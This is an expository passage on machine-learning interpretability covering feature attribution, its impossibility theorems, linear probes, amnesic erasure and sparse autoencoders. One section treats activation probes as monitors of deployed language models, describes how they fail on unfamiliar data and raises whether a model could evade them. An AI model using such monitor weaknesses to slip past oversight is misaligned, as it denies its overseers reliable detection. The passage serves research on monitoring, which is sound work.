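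Chen and colleagues accept both rules, for different purposes. Independent replacement suits someone debugging a model, who needs to know which fields the model uses. Conditional replacement suits someone who suspects that a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated fields. But conditional replacement can also mislead. In one study, it gave high importance to body mass index in a mortality model that didn't have it as an input. Accepting both rules still seems the most reasonable position, provided that whoever publishes the scores says which rule produced them, because a reader who sees "monthly income: 0.5" will probably assume that the model uses monthly income.

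Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out. Few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, and matching on more features soon leaves only the original record. Researchers can fit a second model to supply the missing values or to predict the average output directly. But Chen and colleagues warn that the quality of these approximations is hard to check, because the correct answer is usually unknown.

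### Replacements from generative models

For images, a generative model can fill in a removed region based on the rest of the picture. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used such a model to search for the regions that most changed a classifier's decision when filled in. Their maps of these regions were more compact and had fewer artefacts than those from earlier methods. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added a similar model to three existing removal methods. All three scored better on measures of accuracy and became less sensitive to their settings, both on ImageNet and on a collection of photos of places.

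However, a realistic filling can restore the evidence a researcher meant to remove. If the researcher cuts out a junco's beak and the program paints a plausible beak in its place, the junco logit may barely change, even if the classifier relies on beaks. In the income example, removing the annual figure and inferring it from the monthly one likewise leaves the output at 1.

More recent work uses generative models to choose the baseline and path for Integrated Gradients. A black baseline gives black pixels no credit, and the straight line from it to the input passes through unnaturally dark photos. A generative flow turns random noise into a realistic image through many small steps. Running it backwards from a photo produces a noise image that serves as the baseline, and the images in between form a curved path that replaces the straight line.

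Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested which of these changes helps. They compared 15 methods on three image collections (ImageNet, pets and flowers) with two classifiers, using nine measures. Two of the measures delete or insert pixels in order of their scores and track the classifier's confidence. Good scores should make confidence fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The averages were:

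| Integrated Gradients with | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| PixelDiT flow model | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| One random noise baseline, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Sixteen random noise baselines, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The generative methods clearly beat the black baseline, but plain noise did at least as well without a generative model. Kavak and Wachinger then undid the changes one at a time. Straightening the diffusion model's paths improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3. For PixelDiT, whose paths are already straighter, it improved results in 10 and worsened them in 13. Giving each photo a noise baseline made for another photo helped in 33 of 96 comparisons and hurt in 7. A single random noise image did better than the full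 diffusion method in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in none. Against PixelDiT, it did better in 23 and worse in 5. Most of the remaining comparisons showed no significant difference.

This is good evidence that the gains came mainly from abandoning the black baseline. It is weaker evidence about whether realistic replacements are worthwhile, because the deletion and insertion tests fill removed pixels with the average colour of the training images and so reward scores that predict the effect of an artificial change. Kavak and Wachinger also didn't test methods that follow paths through a generative model's compressed representation of images, the painting methods of Chang and colleagues, or those of Agarwal and Nguyen.

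### When the baseline fits the question

In some uses, removal scores are not arbitrary. Suppose a lender's model has ten fields with clear meanings, and a refused applicant asks why a particular approved applicant did better. The approved applicant's record is the natural baseline. The lender can run the model on all 1,024 combinations of the two records and compute the Shapley values exactly. Each field's Shapley value is the average change in the loan score when that field switches from the approved applicant's value to the refused applicant's, over all orders of switching the fields. Anyone with access to the model can reproduce these numbers. Validity is also much less of a worry if none of the mixed records is contradictory.

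The appropriate baseline depends on the question. Chen and colleagues note that comparing an older man with other older men explains why his predicted risk of death is unusual for his group, which a comparison with the whole population would not. They also respond to the complaint that Shapley values come in too many versions. They point out that correlated features cause the same difficulty in ordinary linear regression, where quite different coefficients can predict equally well, and that conditional and independent replacement give the same scores when features are independent.

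These methods can also suit text, particularly when a classifier uses only which words are present. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to such a classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanation of one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Deleting a header word leaves an ordinary post, so the intervention was reasonable. Word counts from the training data also supported the explanation, as "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

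A well-defined score may still not help the person who receives it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they replace missing features. The models were logistic regressions and decision-tree ensembles for tasks such as credit and fraud detection, which is where the defenders' case should be strongest. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than they were with no explanation. Several versions made the reviewers more confident. Conditional replacement raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58 per cent, and replacement with the average raised them by 49 per cent.

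## What can be proved about attribution scores

A refused applicant who sees a strongly negative score for income may conclude that earning a little more would have helped. The applicant is using an attribution score to predict how the model treats similar applications, and earlier examples showed that this can fail for particular models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved more generally that, for a large family of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing unless the user knows something more about the model.

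### Two properties that fix the scores

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. When the baseline is a distribution of inputs, completeness requires the scores $\phi_j$ to add up to the output minus the baseline's average output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $X$ follows the baseline distribution. Linearity matters for models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. Each feature then gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. A model with one feature has only one score, so completeness determines it:

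$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)].$$

If a loan model adds points for income to points for debts, income's score must be the applicant's points for income minus the average points for income in the baseline. SHAP with independent replacement satisfies this formula. So does Integrated Gradients, with the points at its single baseline in place of the average. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) derives the same formula for a single baseline from slightly different rules, one of which gives any unused feature a score of 0. Plain gradients and LIME are not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

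The formula is a sensible way to compare this applicant's income with others. But it depends only on the points at one income and an average over many, which don't determine whether the points rise or fall just above the applicant's income.

### Interpreting a score as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of scores as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as income increases within some window around the applicant's income. The user sees all the scores and applies a rule to them, which may involve chance. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that the rule reports a rise when the scores are $\phi$. Its sensitivity and specificity are

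$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \text{ rises}} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \text{ falls}} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big].$$

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of being right about the rising model on which it does worst, and specificity is the same for falling models. Someone who ignores the scores and reports a rise with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$. The theorem is that every rule satisfies

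$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so no rule improves on this trade-off. If a rule detects at least 90 per cent of rises whatever the rising model, there is a falling model for which it wrongly reports a rise at least 90 per cent of the time.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline distribution must sometimes produce values outside the window around the input. Second, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Many neural networks use units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These networks compute piecewise linear functions, and a large enough one can represent any continuous piecewise linear function.

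### Two models with the same score

A model with one feature $z$ is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline distribution be uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the input 0.1 and the window $[-0.1, 0.3]$. Inside the window, one model is $f(z) = z$, which rises, and the other is $f(z) = 0.2 - z$, which falls. Both give 0.1 at the input, and both average 0.1 over the window. A few straight segments outside the window can make both average 0.1 there too. The window covers a fifth of the range, so each model's score is

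$$0.1 - (0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 0.$$

A rule that uses only the score reports a rise with the same probability $q$ for both models. It is therefore correct with probability $q$ for the rising model and $1-q$ for the falling one. Its sensitivity is at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1-q$, so they sum to at most 1.

The same holds for scores other than 0. If a model averages $m$ outside the window, its score is $0.08 - 0.8m$. The rising model scores −0.5 if $m = 0.725$, and the falling model scores 0.5 if $m = -0.525$, so the signs can be the reverse of what a reader would expect. Knowing the scores of other features doesn't help either, because a model can add up one such function per feature, and linearity then allows each score to be set separately.

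The same construction works for other kinds of behaviour within the window. For example, a model could be flat there, so that small changes to the feature don't affect the output, and the feature could still have any score.

### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a method that fails on a few contrived models but works well on most. However, a short calculation shows that the sign of a score can often be wrong even for very simple models drawn at random.

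Suppose a model has one feature and follows two straight segments between the baseline and the input. The segment that ends at the input covers a share $w$ of the distance and has slope $b$, while the other has slope $a$. The score is proportional to $(1-w)a + wb$, but the direction of a small change depends only on $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on 0, the signs disagree with probability

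$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}\right).$$

This is 25 per cent when the local segment covers half of the distance and 46 per cent when it covers a tenth. It approaches 50 per cent as the segment shrinks, because the score then depends almost entirely on the model's behaviour outside the segment.

Real networks don't have independent random slopes, so experiments on trained networks are better evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution scores on tabular and image datasets for two tasks, recourse (inferring whether changing a feature would move the output in the desired direction) and identifying spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did no better than guessing. This is evidence that ordinary training can produce the problem, though both tasks concerned the model's behaviour near an input. A bank comparing an applicant with an average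 borrower needs something closer to what these scores measure.

### Gradients and direct queries

For small enough changes to an input, the plain gradient correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls, while complete and linear methods can fail to. If a differentiable model's gradient for income is positive, a sufficiently small rise in income must raise the output. How small the rise must be depends on the model. A tiny, rapid ripple like Srinivas and Fleuret's can make the gradient negative at a point even if the output rises over any change larger than the ripple.

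Someone who can run the model can directly test how changing an input affects its output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can answer a well-specified question, and argue that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. Suppose a bank wants to know what share of income rises of up to $5,000 would get an applicant approved. It can pick 185 rises at random from that range and run the model on each. By a standard result in statistics, the share approved in this sample will be within 10 percentage points of the true share with at least 95 per cent probability. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of fields.

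A guarantee that covers every possible rise in income requires a limit on how fast the model's score can change. If the loan score can't change by more than 0.0001 per dollar, testing incomes $100 apart puts every untested income within $50 of a tested one, so its score is within 0.005 of a known score. This is practical for one field, but a full grid over 24 fields with ten values each would need $10^{24}$ runs.

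Direct queries also require someone to decide which question matters. A user who has no idea why a model failed may want attribution scores to suggest where to look, as they did for the flawed molecule network, and can then use direct queries to check the suggestion.

### No method fits every neighbourhood

Attribution methods disagree partly because they correspond to different questions, which involve different changes to the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all approximate the network with a linear model around one input. The methods differ in which altered inputs the approximation should fit (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure error. SmoothGrad adds random noise to every feature, and its result approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input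 down by a random factor. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features off and weight the combinations differently.

Their "no free lunch" theorem says that a good fit in one neighbourhood can't ensure a good fit in all of them. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of simple models that may serve as explanations, and $\ell$ the error of a simple model $g$ at an input $x$. The distance from the network to this set is

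$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, x),$$

the largest error that even the best simple model makes somewhere. Whichever explanation a method picks, it must have an error of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ at some input, and a neighbourhood that includes this input is one where the explanation does badly.

In the savings and guarantor example, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1, the output is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at the other three corners. For any weighted sum plus a constant, the values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ must add up to the same total as those at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The model's totals are 1 and 2. The errors at the four corners have to make up this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, however much computation goes into choosing the weights.

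This result is limited because the bad neighbourhood might be far from any input the user cares about. Once someone has chosen a neighbourhood, there is a best linear approximation for it. There is also no obstacle if the network is itself one of the simple models, since the distance is then 0.

Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features each method scored as least important and counted a smaller change in the prediction as better. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when the researchers replaced features with zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when the researchers added noise instead.

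### When the user knows the model is simple

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked what an explanation adds to the prediction itself. Suppose a user knows only that the model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$. The prediction at $x_0$ narrows the possibilities to the first set below, and the explanation $E(f, x_0)$ narrows them to the second:

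$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}.$$

An explanation is called informative here if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out a pattern in a tiny region around the explained input $x_0$ is enough. Common methods still don't meet it when the model class is rich. The table includes counterfactual explanations, which give an input that gets a different decision, such as a similar application that the model would approve.

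| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness | Functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP, independent replacement | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Continuous functions; decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with a known maximum depth |
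| Nearest counterfactual | | All of these classes |

For gradients, the proof starts with any model that gives the right prediction at $x_0$ and changes it in a tiny region around $x_0$ so that its gradient matches the reported one. The model's predictions on the sampled inputs stay the same, so the gradient rules nothing out. A limit on steepness, which was enough for direct queries, doesn't prevent this change. Explanations for more inputs don't help either, because the proof can change the model around each of them in the same way.

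The result for SHAP also holds for models that add up one deep tree per feature. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such a model, so its scores for an applicant are correct. But income can make a completely different contribution for another applicant who earns almost the same amount, because the tree is deep.

The nearest counterfactual is informative because every closer input gets the original decision. In practice, programs search for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so a closer input might also change the decision.

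Günther and colleagues accept local explanations as heuristics for debugging and exploring data, and reject the conclusion that they are useless. Their definition also requires certainty, but a user who thinks smooth models are more likely than jagged ones can reasonably learn something from a gradient even if it rules nothing out for certain. They leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. When people need reliable conclusions, Günther and colleagues recommend including information about how simple or stable the model is with the explanation.

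Guarantees therefore exist mainly where people need them least. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (Jessica Hullman, 2023) makes this point while describing a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, who also worked on the study with Günther. The talk covered an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features, triples and so on. These scores describe a model faithfully once they include its largest interactions. If all 24 fields of a loan model can interact, that could require $2^{24}$ terms, or nearly 17 million, which is too many for any applicant to read.

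Even for a linear model, correct scores don't show which features are related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes results on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but get non-zero scores. Suppose one field of a medical record contains a disease signal plus a scanner's background level, and another contains the background level alone. A linear model can recover the signal by subtracting the second field from the first. The model uses the second field, so a non-zero score for that field is correct, but a doctor would be wrong to infer that the background level is a sign of disease.

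### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

One objection to these proofs is that gradient descent doesn't pick functions at random, so it may rarely produce models like the ones they use. Those models behave one way near an input and another way elsewhere, so that the two effects cancel in the score. If trained networks are close to linear over the relevant range, attribution scores should work well.

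Taimeskhanov and Garreau make part of this precise for smooth models with $d$ features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Consider a complete and linear method that ignores unused features and whose scores change only slightly when the model's outputs do. They prove that its scores equal

$$\nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \|r\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\,d\,M,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $x'$ is the baseline. $L$ measures how strongly the scores react to a change in the model, and $M$ is the model's largest curvature anywhere. If the model is linear, $M = 0$ and the scores are exactly the gradient times the change from the baseline.

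For real networks, however, the bound may be too loose to use. For a small colour photo with 3,072 pixel values, the bound is $1{,}536\,LM$, so even slight curvature allows a large remainder. Piecewise linear networks also have sharp corners, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing out first, but the curvature at a corner grows without limit as the amount of smoothing approaches zero.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) argues that limiting a model's steepness isn't enough to make its SHAP scores reliable either. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) changes the function $v(S)$ from which SHAP computes its scores, and offers guarantees against known failures.

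The objection is still a good reason not to treat the impossibility theorem as a forecast of how often scores will mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to that question, though they cover only certain datasets and tasks. But someone who relies on trained networks being well behaved needs evidence that this particular network is, and its attribution scores don't provide it.

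Training can also produce different functions from the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when some features are correlated, no method can rank every pair of features by overall importance, match every model and remain stable between training runs. Suppose one run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking of these two features must either change between runs or fail to match one of the models. The authors found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

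One recommendation is to average scores over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between features that can't be separated using the data. This suits a scientist who wants to know what the data support. But a refused applicant needs an explanation of the specific model used in the decision, so a ranking that changes when the model changes may be appropriate.

A more encouraging theorem covers the common practice of averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over a dataset and dropping the features with low averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) first show that this can drop a feature the model depends on. They construct a model with two features whose data lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point on the ring, even though the model's output there depends on that feature.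 This happens because SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, and they chose the outputs at those points to cancel the feature's effect on its SHAP value.

To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores. They prove that a small average then means that dropping the feature has little effect, whatever function the network computes. This holds even for Kernel SHAP's estimates, however far they are from the true Shapley values. But shuffling creates contradictory records, such as a high annual income with a low monthly one, so a large average might come entirely from records that no applicant could submit.

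## Reading information out of activations

Researchers use probing to look for information in a network's activations instead of scoring its inputs. At every layer, a language model computes an activation, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each word or word fragment. A researcher may want to know whether that list encodes a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the gender of a loan applicant.

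### How a linear probe works

The researcher runs the finished network on labelled examples and stores the activation $h$ that one layer produces for each. The researcher then trains a small classifier on the stored activations. In its linear form, the probe computes a probability for each label as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $A$ has one row of weights per label and $b$ has one number per label. For a yes-or-no property this reduces to

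$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

so the probe amounts to a direction $w$ among the activations and a threshold. Gradient descent chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p(\text{right label})$, and the researcher scores the result on examples that the probe hasn't seen.

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe that labelled names of people, places and organisations with 94 per cent accuracy, but always giving the most common label would have been right 86 per cent of the time. Many studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

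Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image classifiers (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that probing was most productive from 2016 to 2019, when researchers built a large catalogue of the information present in activations. Many of them took a probe's high score for a property as a sign that the network relied on that property.

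### Presence and use

A two-number activation shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a lender's network ends with $h = (h_1, h_2)$. The first number summarises the applicant's finances. The second is 1 for women and −1 for men, perhaps because an early layer picked it up from the applicant's title and training never removed it. The loan score is

$$s = h_1.$$

A probe with $w = (0, 5)$ and $b = 0$ gives every woman a 99.3 per cent probability of being a woman and every man a 0.7 per cent probability, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. Setting $h_2$ to 0 for everyone lowers the probe's accuracy to 50 per cent if half of the applicants are women, but doesn't change any of the loan scores.

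Another lender's network produces the same activations but computes the score as $s = h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$. The probe is the same because its training doesn't involve the step from activations to score. But erasing $h_2$ in this network raises every woman's score by 0.5 and lowers every man's by 0.5. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate whether the network ignores gender or discriminates by it.

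Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs make this their main objection to probes, and classify it as a failure of agreement. That classification seems right only when someone reports the result as "the network considers gender". The narrower claim that gender is decodable from this layer implies nothing about loan scores, so no intervention on the score can contradict it.

### Random labels as a control

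A high score might not even be good evidence about the activations. If they preserve the identity of each word, a powerful enough probe could learn almost any labelling of words by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. These tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

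| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 points on the meaningless one. On a different task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this size scored slightly higher with random targets (93.0 per cent) than with the real ones (92.3 per cent).

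The control could also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that probes can identify individual words more easily from that layer.

Other researchers soon questioned the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the control doesn't resemble a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study by that measure, although the study's other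 test found the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly someone could transmit the labels using the activations, which takes into account the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy. Control tasks are still in use despite these objections, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). However, even a perfectly selective probe would produce the same result for both lenders.

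### Properties that the task didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties of their input that can't help with their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They built similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary data.

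The table shows probe accuracy for one of their networks, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Some networks started with word representations pretrained on other text, and others learned them from scratch.

| Property | Pretrained words, property varies | Pretrained words, property constant | From scratch, property varies | From scratch, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
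| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probes could detect a property almost as well when it was useless for the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings, but some remained even without them. This isn't very surprising, since a network that encodes which verb is in the input will usually encode its tense too, and training did nothing to remove the tense.

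In their next experiment, the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, $a$ or $b$, and they inserted a $c$ at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the $c$ well above chance. Networks with smaller activations kept less of this useless information. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative result from a probe can be more meaningful than a positive one, because a network can't use information that isn't there. Even then, a linear probe may miss information stored in a non-linear form.

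### Erasing a property

To test use, a researcher has to intervene. Elazar and colleagues erased a property from the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, and measured whether it became worse at predicting words. Given a probe direction $w$, they removed it from every activation:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

This probe then fails, but a new one may find the property along another direction. They therefore trained a new probe, removed its directions as well, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Damaging any activation badly enough will hurt a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent before they removed any directions.

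| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues trained probes that found phrase boundaries in BERT's activations with over 80 per cent accuracy, yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer, so the result only shows that the remaining computation didn't depend on it. They also found no correlation between how accurately probes could detect a property and how important it was for predicting words, though with six properties they could have detected only a very strong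 correlation.

The large falls in the top rows are less convincing. To erase grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties with two methods that alter the activations less. For each label, mean projection removes the one direction that separates the label's average activation from the average of the rest. LEACE removes all the linear information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. For grammatical relations, both methods removed 41 directions instead of hundreds. The table gives word accuracy after erasure, with the result of the matching random removal in brackets.

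| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this run, INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so its results for those two are not evidence that BERT uses them. With the gentler methods, erasing a property always did more damage than random removal, which supports the original claim that BERT uses grammar to predict words. But the estimated effect is much smaller. Erasing grammatical relations caused a drop of 87 points in the original study, compared with 15 using mean projection and 7 using LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the test for phrase boundaries because the data were not available.

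Even a precise eraser can change more than the property it targets. Suppose men in the first lender's data have slightly better finances, so that $h_1$ averages 0.2 for men and −0.2 for women. Setting $h_2$ to 0 leaves some information about gender in $h_1$. To remove it, an eraser might lower every man's $h_1$ by 0.2 and raise every woman's by 0.2. All the loan scores would change, although the network ignores $h_2$. Whether the network then counts as using gender is the same question raised by the annual and monthly income fields, where conditional replacement gave credit to a field the model ignored.

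Elazar and colleagues partly tested for such side effects by giving the model back the correct labels, retraining its final step and checking whether accuracy recovered. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored accuracy to about 97 per cent with the gentler methods.

### Probes as monitors

Whether a model uses the information found in its activations matters much less for monitoring. A monitor that warns when a chatbot is helping with a cyberattack only has to find information that reliably accompanies the attack.

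Probes also require little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. On an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe for one property needs 4,096 multiplications per word fragment, whereas a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use probes to monitor deployed language models.

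The main question for a monitor is whether it still works on data unlike its training set, and the record is mixed. Probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 to recognise true statements later failed on negated statements, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They may have detected something that merely correlated with truth in the training sentences. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that the performance of probes that graded language learners' proficiency fell by 37.9 per cent on texts from other collections, apparently because the probes had relied partly on language and topic.

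*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) helps explain such failures. A linear probe could partly separate a language model's right answers from its wrong ones when the probe had trained on the same kind of question. The separation weakened when the researchers left the test dataset out of the training data, and largely disappeared when they trained the probe on a different task. But new probes trained on each dataset still did well, so the activations still contained the information, in a form that the old probe didn't fit. With a two-number activation, this would be like $h_1$ tracking correctness on one set of questions and $h_2$ tracking it on another.

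Probes did better in *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of errors where a language model confuses whose obligation is whose in a text. In all six models tested, a probe trained once detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did. Its average advantage was 0.100 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136), and it kept an advantage when the names, obligations and distracting text were new and when there was more interference. However, these were all changes to one kind of artificial test, and a deployed monitor faces less orderly changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and with conversations of several turns, which are hard for language models too.

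Monitors often have to work on data that nobody has collected yet, and their training examples are almost always synthetic. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* finds that the amount required depends on how many kinds of case the examples have to cover. It cites earlier truthfulness probes that did as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes its labels from another language model and tests only on passages which that model labeled. It leaves open whether the probes carry over to other deployed systems and whether they would catch a model that tries to evade them. The second question matters more if developers use probe scores as a training signal.

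### What interventions can show

Probes can also help to show that a model uses the information they find, if researchers use that information to change the activations. *Legible Failures* compared the probe's reading with the model's answer and, where the two differed, pushed the activations towards the probe's reading. Accuracy rose in all eight models, even though the procedure didn't use the correct answers. So the activations often contained the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, and pushing them along the chosen direction affected the output.

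Madsen and colleagues reply that even a direction that works for steering may not be one the model normally uses. For example, suppose the first lender's activation had a third number, $h_3$, that is 0 for every real applicant, and the score were $s = h_1 + h_3$. Setting $h_3$ to 1 would raise the score by 1, but erasing $h_3$ would not change any real applicant's score, because it is already 0. Steering shows that an output can respond to a direction, while erasure shows whether the output depended on that direction for the inputs tested. Someone who claims that a network uses gender should ideally have both kinds of evidence, from interventions that keep the activations close to ones the network normally produces.

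### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to choose a property before training a probe to detect it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a set of properties without anyone choosing them first. The method is based on the hypothesis that a network can represent many more properties than an activation has numbers, as long as only a few are present at once. Each property would have its own direction, and the activation would be the sum of the active directions.

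The autoencoder tries to recover these directions. For an activation $h$, it computes a long list of strengths $z$ and uses them to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

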